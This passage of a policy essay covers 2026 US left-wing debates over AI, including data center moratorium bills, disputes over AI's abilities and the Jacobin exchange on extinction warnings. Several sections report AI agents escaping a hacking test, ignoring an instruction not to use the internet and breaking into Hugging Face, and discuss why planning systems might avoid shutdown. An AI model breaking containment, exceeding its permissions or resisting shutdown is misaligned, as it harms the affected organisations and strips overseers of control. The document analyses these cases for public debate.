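The federal bill has made little progress. At the end of August, Sanders was still the only sponsor of the Senate version, which had not advanced since its referral to the Commerce Committee in March, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that Frank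 Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium that week. The House bill is before his committee, which he is in line to chair when Democrats take control of the House in January.

After the midterms, Sanders demanded a "national data center moratorium now". Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted Democrats to begin with a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. On November 17, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium in a statement, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Both bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A moratorium would face the same obstacles in the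 Senate as Trahan's bill and need the signature of a president who wants to build data centers on public land.

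## The 2026 dispute over whether the left has dismissed AI

In February 2026, a month before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to take AI seriously. His essay in Transformer, *The left is missing out on AI*, opens with a complaint from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI that the left has abandoned discussion of humanity's long-term future to the right. Kagan-Kans agrees, and thinks left-wing intellectuals have decided that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore, and will therefore have little say over a technology that could change billions of lives.

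His main evidence is quotations from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and *n+1*, magazines that left-wing intellectuals read and write for. He also cites the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and the podcast host Will Menaker, who responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first.

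Kagan-Kans says that writers who consider AI trivial usually explain the trillions of dollars companies have invested in it by calling it a fraud, as Bender and Hanna do in *The AI Con*. He finds it odd that the same writers say AI cannot do workers' jobs and also accuse bosses of replacing workers with it. But both claims can be true. A phone company might fire 500 call center staff, install a chatbot that gives bad answers, and still save money because its customers have nowhere else to go.

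Kagan-Kans is more sympathetic to the reasons for the skepticism. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the view that AI is just autocomplete, told him that the technology industry lost credibility by spending a decade on cryptocurrency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said people doubt executives who warn that their product may destroy the world and then build it. Kagan-Kans also blames a split among researchers. Optimists about AI tend to leave universities for companies, which have the computing power, so people who trust only professors hear mostly from skeptics. He thinks the split has probably made the industry too optimistic as well.

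A historian who commented on the essay wrote that the mood in the humanities is different, and that scholars there worry mainly about students who use AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. Scholars who worry about this assume that AI can already write a passable essay.

Kagan-Kans makes an exception for politicians, citing Sanders, Alex Bores and a strategist for Zohran Mamdani. Bores said voters came to him worried about what AI could do. Kagan-Kans also exempts The New Yorker, *New York* magazine and The New York Times, so the "left" of his title is mostly other magazines, academics and people on social media.

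### Understanding and ability

The word "autocomplete" refers to how companies train language models to predict the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. After a vast number of corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

Emily Bender argues that training on text alone cannot teach a model what words mean. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller distinguish form, the marks or sounds that make up language, from meaning, which links form to what a speaker wants to convey about the world. They conclude that a model cannot learn this link from its training text because the text contains only form.

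Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defense. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

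A current chatbot would give sensible advice about the bear, but Bender can say that it is drawing on what thousands of people have written about bears and sticks. She holds that training on form cannot "in principle" produce meaning, so better answers are no evidence against her. Her claim is about whether the system understands what its words refer to, which is separate from its ability to do tasks.

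The popular version of her argument runs the two together, as if a system that understands nothing could not do much. Kagan-Kans's quotations are themselves a mixture:

| Writer or magazine | Claim | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| The New Republic | Chatbots predict the next word and cannot think or understand language | Understanding |
| Tyler Austin Harper of The Atlantic | Language models will never understand anything | Understanding |
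| *n+1*, on language models | They process patterns and offer neither judgment nor intelligence | Understanding |
| The Nation | AI knows things only as a calculator does, so it cannot learn and develop as a person would | Both |
| The New York Review of Books | Chatbots rearrange what people have written and do not go beyond it | Ability |
| *n+1*, on the AI bubble | Progress is already slowing and will stall | Ability |

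Half of these are compatible with AI that could do most office work. Kagan-Kans treats them all as dismissals of the technology, which is unfair to some of the writers, although many of their readers probably take them that way.

He also objects to the claim about understanding, arguing that predicting text well may require a model to build some internal picture of the world. For example, a model will be better at finishing a story about pouring two liters of water into a one-liter bottle if it keeps track of the volume. He adds that there is no agreed definition of "understanding" and that the human brain may work partly by prediction.

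His strongest objection is that companies no longer train models only to predict text. They also reward answers that people prefer and train models to work through problems step by step. A model that is rewarded when its programs run correctly learns something about what programs do, as well as how they look. This doesn't prove that the model understands programs, but Bender's argument assumed training on form alone, so she would need a new argument for a model trained this way.

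### What AI has managed to do

Kagan-Kans supports his view of AI's abilities with revenue, investment and how quickly people adopted ChatGPT. Investors have been wrong before, so tests of those abilities are better evidence.

He could have cited some from the previous year. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary school students. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the contest's graders gave it a gold-medal score. That September OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest in the five hours allowed, one more than the best human team. The problems in both contests were new, so the models could not have copied the answers, although they could use methods from their training.

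Contest problems have definite solutions and clear ways to check them, whereas ordinary programming can also involve finding out what the customer wants. But even skeptics now accept that AI can do some ordinary programming. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion on July 31, 2026, the technology journalist Brian Merchant, one of Kagan-Kans's main critics, said there was little controversy over whether AI could write code. In *Capitalist Unrealism*, the socialist writer Danny Katch also accepts that AI has automated some writing and coding, but agrees with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that a "sentence-continuation machine" is not conscious.

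The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence from cybersecurity, because OpenAI's agents strayed from the simulated tasks in a hacking test and attacked a real target. Their hacking skills aren't surprising, given the test, but their ability to sustain a long attack is more notable. The International AI Safety Report, using evidence up to December 2025, had said that agents lost track of long tasks. Seven months later, a group of them carried out an attack with many steps. That is hard to reconcile with *n+1*'s fall 2025 prediction that progress would stall. The magazine could still be right that investors will lose a lot of money, as they did when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, but the internet kept growing after that crash.

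None of these results shows that the models understand anything. But a proof can be correct even if its author does not understand it, and a stolen password works even if the thief does not know what a password is. If no performance could ever show that a model understands, then no one can predict how a model will perform from its lack of understanding. Electronic computers replaced human calculators without understanding arithmetic, so The Nation's comparison with a calculator should not reassure people who worry about their jobs.

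Understanding does matter for other questions, such as whether a chatbot deserves moral consideration. A system that lacks understanding may also fail in strange ways when circumstances change, as the agent trained to collect a coin did when researchers moved the coin. Skeptics have good reason to warn a hospital about such failures, but the hospital also needs testing to learn how often they happen.

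Kagan-Kans compares the claim that AI "just predicts the next word" to an old argument against climate science. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to warm the planet until one learns how it absorbs infrared radiation. The comparison fits the mistake, since in both cases people infer a small effect from a small-sounding cause. But it is misleading about the people who make the mistake, because climate denial protected oil companies from regulation, whereas most of the left's AI skeptics want stricter rules for the companies they criticize. Climate scientists also agree far more about warming than AI researchers do about where their field is going.

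### Merchant's reply and the polls

Merchant answered the essay in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, on his newsletter Blood in the Machine. He points out that most Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often stopped data centers, and that state laws to restrain AI are popular. He attributes much of this to left-liberal criticism of what AI does to workers, artists and the environment, though he says AI executives have also frightened people with their own forecasts. He suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the subject.

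The polls support him on public concern. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in June 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party, but their share fell nine points after 2023. By March 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, the month of the essay, found Democrats more distrustful of both AI companies and the government. In the table, the Pew figures for each party include people who lean toward it.

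| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 49% | 28% |
| AI is developing faster than they expected | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 58% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | Pew, February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively | Pew, February 2026 | 74% | 61% |

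Concern about AI doesn't by itself answer Kagan-Kans, because one person may worry that AI is good enough to take her job, while another worries that his insurer is using a bad AI system to reject claims. The question about pace is a better test. Most Democrats said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 6 percent said slower, which suggests they don't see it as a fad. Worry also doesn't seem to come from knowing little about AI. Quinnipiac University found that 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

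It is harder to show that the left caused the concern. Republicans were more worried than Democrats from 2021 to 2023, and they probably didn't get that worry from left-wing magazines. The change of president may explain some of the later shift. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, as Trump replaced Biden, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose by 20 points, while the Republican share fell by nine.

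Public concern hasn't given Democrats a clear advantage either. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51 percent of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error. AI also isn't a priority for most voters. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll from around the start of June in which 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent ranked AI among their top two issues.

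Kagan-Kans also feared that the left would refuse to use AI while the right learned to use it well. He cites a survey in which 44 percent of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people with strong views. Very liberal people were more likely than very conservative people to have tried AI (71 percent against 61), but less likely to use it regularly (18 percent against 28). The parties as a whole barely differ. In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), about a third of both Democrats and Republicans used AI many times or almost every day. So there is some evidence that committed left-wingers and party professionals are avoiding AI, but not that Democratic voters in general are.

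### What the left had done by February 2026

Kagan-Kans opens by listing labor among the parts of society that have begun to engage with AI, then says the left has not. This leaves unions out of the left, though they had been dealing with AI for years. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs. The actors' union and SEIU later supported California's SB 1047, which addressed the risk of AI causing mass casualties rather than its use in Hollywood.

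Progressive groups and legislators had also acted on AI. Economic Security California Action had helped pass SB 53, New York had enacted Bores's RAISE Act, and more than 230 groups had joined the call for a data center moratorium, which Sanders had endorsed. Kagan-Kans mentions Bores as a candidate who cares about AI but does not mention the law he had sponsored. Not all of this work had succeeded by February 2026. Newsom had vetoed one version of California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Merchant cites, and did not sign another until September.

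Kagan-Kans also credits the right with being more alert to AI, mainly because conservative magazines such as *The New Atlantis* discuss it in more depth. That may be true of the magazines, but Republicans in Congress spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, and the left helped defeat those attempts.

Achiam's original complaint was narrower than the essay's title, and the critics were closer to the truth on that narrower point. The left had mostly dealt with jobs, electricity and products already on sale. Sanders had written about AI escaping human control, but he had not proposed a treaty or a limit on the most capable systems, and left-wing magazines rarely discussed what either should look like. Even *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a writer's account of their own cover story about extinction risk, complained that the left by and large was not engaging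 seriously with AI.

Some theorists debated socialism and AI in a bitter exchange in The Ideas Letter, including the writer Evgeny Morozov, the economic historian Aaron Benanav and the scholar Leif Weatherby. Weatherby sees AI as the product of a long merger between computation and neoliberal government. Kagan-Kans names only Aaron Bastani, whose 2019 book imagines machines freeing people from most work. According to Aftermath, a left-leaning culture site, Bastani does not seem to like generative AI.

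### Bracy's middle position

In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, although her own work is evidence against him. She runs TechEquity, a California group that leads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights, consumer and other organizations. They base their policies on the assumption that AI will have profound effects. She agrees with Merchant that the left is doing better than its critics think, but gives much of the credit to AI billionaires, whose way of talking about the future repels people.

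She thinks the left lacks a story that moves people. Progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and corporate power, while conservatives talk about children, marriage and the dignity of work. The most persuasive case she has heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon. She also says progressive groups have less money than either the right or the AI safety groups, which she thinks reserve their harshest criticism for the left. After a conference in New Orleans hosted by the Future of Life Institute, she wondered why she had never met most of the parents and religious leaders there.

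Bracy says that politically it "doesn't really matter" whether AI is about to match human abilities, because it is already changing society. That is true for a campaign that only needs to get people to care, but less true once the campaign has to choose what to ask for. Suppose a city plans to use AI to decide who gets housing benefits. If the system makes many mistakes, a right to have a caseworker review each decision would protect tenants and keep caseworkers employed. If it makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do, tenants may not want the review, and the union would do better to bargain over retraining and pay. Neither measure would affect a company testing a far more capable system in its own lab.

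## The Jacobin exchange on whether extinction warnings are marketing

By September 2026, researchers at the AI companies were publicly warning of extinction, and the left began to argue about their motives. Over the summer, several companies had failed to contain models they were testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Common Dreams reports that Anthropic, Mistral and others later admitted their models had also escaped and got into real organizations' systems.

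At the end of July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose title suggests slowing AI down rather than stopping it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, prefers "pacing" to "pause", but he objects on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Margaret Mitchell had made a similar complaint about the 2023 pause letter.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. He gave the figure as a personal opinion, not a calculation. Geoffrey Hinton called it "not unreasonable" on the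 BBC's Newsnight. Coxon's post spread well beyond the technology world, and soon afterward Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down.

Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, published opposing essays about the warnings on September 16 and 17.

### Seymour's case that the warnings sell AI

Richard Seymour had already called AI risk a "PR game" on X. He makes a more careful argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He starts with criti-hype, a word the Virginia Tech technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". If a company claims that its advertising software can control what shoppers want, a critic who warns that the software will end free will is also telling the public that it works. Seymour thinks extinction warnings have the same effect, because they make AI sound powerful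 enough to be worth enormous investment.

He then argues that the danger is imaginary. In the usual account, which he traces to Nick Bostrom, an unintended goal gives a system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and hide what it is doing. Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. It is a fixed mathematical function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no existence between uses. Researchers may speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do, but in his view the word describes a regular pattern in its output, which causes nothing and so cannot produce further goals such as self-preservation.

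Finally, he explains why people would spread a false alarm about their own product. He doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. He says people at these companies believe that reckless developers will build powerful AI if careful ones don't, so for them "the risk is the justification". The more they fear the technology, the more reason they have to build it first. Their fear can therefore be sincere and still help the company raise money.

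*Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), a summary of the essay in the Italian magazine Internazionale, gives two of Seymour's examples: the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement on September 8 that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Seymour objects that OpenAI drew on the work of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, that nobody had peer-reviewed the result, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, still lists the problem as unsolved.

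The lack of review was a good reason for caution that September. The institute's list is weaker evidence, because its rules require publication and then a two-year wait. The dispute over credit also gives Seymour's argument little support. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumors of the mathematicians' work and used the same broad approach. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had used a language model too, and Buckmaster had planned to say that what mattered was how much a mathematician and a model could now do in a month. If he is right, OpenAI behaved badly and AI is also very good at mathematics.

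### *The AI Con* and Philip Ball

Seymour's argument is close to the one Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make in *The AI Con*. A review in the design magazine Eye says the "con" is a confidence trick, though Bender and Hanna more often write of "hype". They recommend looking up the sources behind a company's claims. They apply this approach to particular uses of AI in areas such as work and social services, as well as to talk of machines taking over the world.

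They also object to how hype affects investment. Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone's Buying It* says that by the second quarter of 2024 nearly half of venture capital, $27.1 billion, was going to AI and machine learning companies, so anyone who wanted money had a reason to call a product AI. Hanna told KQED that the hype depends on fear of missing out. A hospital manager may buy a diagnostic system she doubts because every other hospital seems to be buying one.

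A confidence trick normally requires somebody who knows the truth. Seymour's version does not, so insiders who prove their sincerity haven't refuted him.

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix argues from within the left against the emphasis on hype. Calling something hype means saying that it doesn't work as well as its sellers claim. Blix thinks AI is a set of political projects, and that removing all the exaggeration would solve hardly any problems. An employer who uses software to watch workers' every movement does more harm if the software works. This position is more durable than Bender and Hanna's, because a critic who relies on AI working badly needs a new argument whenever it improves.

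The science writer Philip Ball, in the British magazine Prospect, objects to how journalists covered Coxon and Hubinger. He says they assumed that people who build AI must know best about its dangers, and treated critics as a token opposing view. He accepts that AI is already displacing workers and taking people's intellectual property, and that malicious users could cause havoc with it, perhaps even by getting help with bioweapons. But he rejects a debate whose terms the industry has set. In his view, both enthusiasts and doomsayers proclaim the technology's awesome power, and the industry defines general intelligence as whatever abilities are measurable and commercially useful.

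Ball is right about expertise, because someone who trains language models may know nothing about how epidemics spread or how governments respond to emergencies, and an estimate of the chance of extinction depends on both. But he goes too far when he says the real counterargument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. Participants in a better-framed discussion, including epidemiologists and trade unionists, would still have to ask how likely the disaster is. He also says that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That was a fair summary a few years ago, but it doesn't fit the general-purpose models that were writing proofs and breaking into computer systems in 2026.

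### Phillips's reply

Leigh Phillips, writing in Jacobin the day after Seymour's essay appeared, agrees that much talk about AI is hype. He understands why people who watched the industry promote cryptocurrency and the Metaverse would distrust it. He also lists earlier predictions of doom, including overpopulation, the Y2K bug, and the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create black holes that would swallow the Earth.

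But he reminds readers that "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" ends with the wolf coming and nobody helping, because they have heard too many false alarms. He concludes that people should examine the evidence for each alarm rather than rely on suspicion of criti-hype alone.

His list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence against the warnings than it looks. The Y2K bug was a real fault, and programmers spent years fixing it. And people can only look back on extinction warnings that did not come true, since nobody would be left to record one that did. They would therefore see a perfect record of survival whether the risks had been negligible or humanity had been lucky.

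Phillips's other main point is that many people who call for precautions have nothing to sell. He names Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, Britain's AI Security Institute, independent academics and whistleblowers. Bailey warned about damage to the banking system, and the institute studies cyberattacks and other catastrophic risks, so these two examples show that people with nothing to sell take AI's dangers seriously, but not that independent experts expect extinction. Phillips seems aware of this, because he says that people can find extinction implausible and still conclude that AI is much more dangerous than the skeptics admit. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio are better examples of independent researchers who fear extinction itself.

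### What a motive to exaggerate can show

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and then hears a chief executive warn of one. If the executive would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, because it impresses investors, the reader's estimate should stay at 3 percent. Seymour's argument about motives can give the reader a reason to disregard the warning, but reducing the estimate to zero would require evidence about the AI systems themselves.

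A warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up for it. Coxon quit his job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Resignations like these are hard to explain as advertising. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* replies that almost everyone else who makes such predictions still works at the companies. That is true, and it makes the warnings of those who stay less convincing.

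But a warning that requires personal sacrifice is mainly evidence that the speaker believes it, and Seymour already grants in his essay that the speaker does. It is better evidence against Seymour's earlier remark about a PR game. Coxon's belief is evidence of the danger itself only to the extent that he knew things outsiders didn't, such as how a new model behaved in tests. People without that access should ask the companies to publish those results before deciding how much to trust him.

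### Whether a machine needs goals of its own

A chess program will protect its queen even though it has no desire to win. It compares possible moves and chooses the ones that lead to stronger positions. Losing the queen usually leads to a weaker one, so nobody has to write a specific rule about protecting it. Seymour says an ascribed goal cannot produce further goals, but this program, with no inner life, reliably does something useful for winning because it calculates consequences. Safety advocates fear that, for the same reason, a system planning in the real world would avoid being switched off.

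Seymour is right that a language model is a fixed function that does nothing between uses. But companies now run models as agents, with software that carries out the model's instructions, feeds the results back to it and saves notes for later. The model doesn't change, but the notes let the agent continue a plan for hours or days. In the July incident, what the agents wrote to one another provided the persistence that Seymour says a model lacks. Common Dreams reports that they left more than 100,000 messages on a shared board.

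His argument does identify a real uncertainty. Talking about a model's goals helps predict what it does in circumstances that researchers have tested, but nobody knows how well such predictions hold elsewhere. A system that pursues a task stubbornly in a test might become confused in the outside world and do nothing coherent. OpenAI's agents kept working together after they left their test environment, so they did not become confused at once, but overpowering governments would require far more than that.

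Seymour, by contrast, argues that the agents behind the break-in did not rebel but did what people had set them up to do, since OpenAI had given them tools and relaxed their safety restrictions to see what they could do. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that some security researchers also blame human error, because the test environment may not have been properly isolated. That would explain how the agents got out, but according to Phillips's Jacobin essay, OpenAI had explicitly told them not to use the internet. Safety advocates' warnings also don't depend on AI rebelling. *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison of AI to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

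The media scholar Nolan Higdon goes further than Seymour in denying that AI is intelligent, but still expects a catastrophe. In Random Length News, a California newspaper, he argues that the "true existential threat" comes from people who put unreliable software in charge of things that competent people used to manage. He mentions search software that confirmed a con artist's claim to be a professional football player because he had posted it all over the internet. A similar error could kill many people if the software were managing a power grid or choosing military targets.

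Higdon's argument shows that serious danger doesn't depend on goals or even on intelligence. His explanation of the break-in, that the agents were too stupid to follow basic instructions, is less convincing. The agents did ignore instructions, but they also found a way out of an isolated network, which a stupid program could not have done.

### Who gains when a company warns of disaster

The computer scientist Cal Newport, who isn't writing from the left, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines an absurd announcement from Ford that its trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

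The comparison leaves out the reason such warnings might help an AI company, which is that the same ability can make an AI product both dangerous and valuable. A model that can break into a bank's computers is also better at finding the bank's security flaws before criminals do, whereas a truck that catches fire isn't any better at carrying furniture. This makes criti-hype more plausible for AI than for trucks.

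How much a company gains depends on what the speaker asks people to do about the danger:

| Warning | What a company might gain | What it might lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI is becoming powerful enough to be dangerous | Investors, recruits and press attention | Nervous customers |
| Careful companies must build it before reckless ones do | A reason to continue and to raise more money | Very little |
| Governments should test every company's models | Public trust, and perhaps an advantage over small rivals | Time, money and some secrecy |
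| Governments should ban superintelligence | Praise for its honesty | The product it hopes to build |

Seymour's argument fits the second warning best. Defector makes a similar point, that insiders want people to stop asking whether to build AI and start asking how. Neither argument explains warnings from people who want a ban very well, since no company could raise money to build superintelligence by persuading Congress to prohibit it. Bernie Sanders had already promised a bill to prohibit it when Seymour wrote.

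Mowshowitz, who takes the extinction warnings seriously, adds that the companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction. He says the pressure is mostly cultural, but that some employees also need permission, especially at Anthropic. If the companies wanted to spread the story, they would encourage their staff to tell it. Seymour, however, describes Hubinger's post as officially approved. Both could be right, because a company can approve a warning that suits it and discourage the rest. Mowshowitz's evidence suggests that companies don't want as many warnings as possible, but they could still use some of them.

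The effect on public opinion looks bad for the industry. Mowshowitz cites polling by David Shor, a Democratic analyst, in which 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and large majorities of both parties supported immediate government action. Another poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen as much in a week as in the previous year.

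Both sides offer little financial evidence. Jacobin's caption to Seymour's essay says the warnings haven't hurt business, while Higdon says stock prices fell as the warnings spread. Stock prices move for many reasons, and neither writer shows that the warnings had any effect. Fear of AI probably helped OpenAI raise money in its early years, when its founders presented it as a safer alternative to Google. By September 2026, politicians were using the same fear to campaign against AI companies, and it was much less useful to the companies.

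That month's events are also evidence against Seymour's claim that unfounded threats divert opposition and regulation. The journalist Jasmine Sun says on ChinaTalk that politicians were talking mainly about data centers when she reported on the subject in mid-August. She says the public's anger over data centers and the companies then merged with fear of uncontrolled agents. This is one reporter's impression, but it fits the campaign for a data center moratorium, where environmentalists added a ban on superintelligence to their demands.

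### Lovely's argument about profit

More than two years earlier, Lovely (2024) had argued in Jacobin that the left's distrust of corporations is a reason to take extinction seriously. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* accepts that the companies want money and power, which Seymour takes as a reason to doubt the warnings. Lovely thinks it makes the warnings more believable. He argues that companies racing for customers will spend less time on safety and give their systems more autonomy, since a rival will if they don't.

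A company can also ignore most of the cost of a disaster. Suppose skipping six months of tests would earn a company $20 billion but create a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. On average, this would cost society $100 billion. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own average loss is only $5 billion. It would make money by skipping the tests, even if its managers believed these figures.

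Lovely's best example of haste is Google, which declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". He also describes how OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, but Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff, most of them threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The episode shows how little power the board had once investors and employees opposed it, but not that profit defeated a safety measure, because reporters later found that the board had acted out of distrust of Altman rather than immediate fears about safety.

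Lovely also answers the objection that someone could simply unplug a dangerous machine. By the time an AI system is powerful enough to threaten humanity, he writes in Obsolete, it will probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. In this scenario, the owners would resist a shutdown even if the machine didn't. Seymour's argument about goals doesn't address this danger, and Seymour himself says people should concentrate on the human decisions behind AI.

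Capitalism isn't the only source of pressure to cut corners. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built a secret biological weapons program, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Governments competing for military advantage could cut the same corners as companies competing for customers. Lovely's argument also concerns how profit changes the odds of extinction. If an AI system could never escape control, competition would produce bad chatbots and unsafe workplaces but not extinction, so a socialist who accepts everything he says about Google still has to judge whether a system could escape.

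Nathan Robinson interviewed Lovely in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* before asking, in September 2026, how AI could kill everyone. They discussed why the public can't trust technology companies to regulate themselves, a point a socialist can accept without accepting the rest of Lovely's argument. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published eight days before Seymour's essay, Lovely again says that managing AI's risks, which he says include extreme labor market disruption, will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

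### Later replies from the left

Sun says the left "got over its distrust of AI safety" in September, and gives Sanders much of the credit. That may be true of some politicians and activists. One Common Dreams writer says he used to consider AI a secondary issue, but the escapes from testing made the danger concrete for him. He now calls the AI race humanity's most urgent threat, and wants unions, climate groups and peace movements to make democratic control of AI a central demand.

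Other left-wing writers did not change their minds. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*, published in Jacobin on September 24, 2026, argues that AI is already causing havoc, so nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe. He is especially worried about war and health care, where exaggerated claims have encouraged people to use systems that aren't ready and to accept their mistakes. This harm from hype is real, and a company that calls its chatbot a brilliant doctor deserves the blame for it. It is less clear that extinction warnings have the same effect, since a nurse who hears that AI systems may deceive people has a reason to check their answers.

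In October, Links' *Big Tech, AI and digital liberation*, an article on a socialist website, repeated that current systems are not intelligent and are not a meaningful step toward superintelligence. It says the systems find related material in a "database" and assemble an answer from it, which is partly wrong because a language model can answer without looking anything up. Both Links and Higdon rely on a finding that about 95 percent of companies' AI projects disappoint, which Links traces to a 2025 study. The finding is useful evidence about whether businesses were getting their money's worth, but it is too old to show what AI agents could do in 2026.

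Hanna repeated her main objection on October 29 in an interview with Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, saying that employers use AI "as a cudgel against the working class". An employer's threat to replace workers with a machine may hold down their wages even if the machine doesn't work. Seymour makes the same point. Phillips, who disagrees with both of them about extinction, wants both unions and government regulation to put pressure on the industry. Hanna and Phillips could both support a union contract that forbids layoffs over AI, which would protect the workers it covers whether or not the machine could do their jobs.

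## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Sanders and Bannon platform

On September 15, 2026, the day before Jacobin published Seymour's essay, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke from the same stage in Washington. Bannon used to be President Trump's chief strategist and now hosts the podcast *War Room*. Both men wanted limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, held the event after nearly a year of recruiting allies on the left and the right. That recruiting had started with a one-sentence statement about superintelligence.

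### The superintelligence statement

The institute published that sentence on October 22, 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

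Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Bannon among the first signatories, along with Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Others included Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an adviser to the pope. More than 50,000 people eventually signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter.

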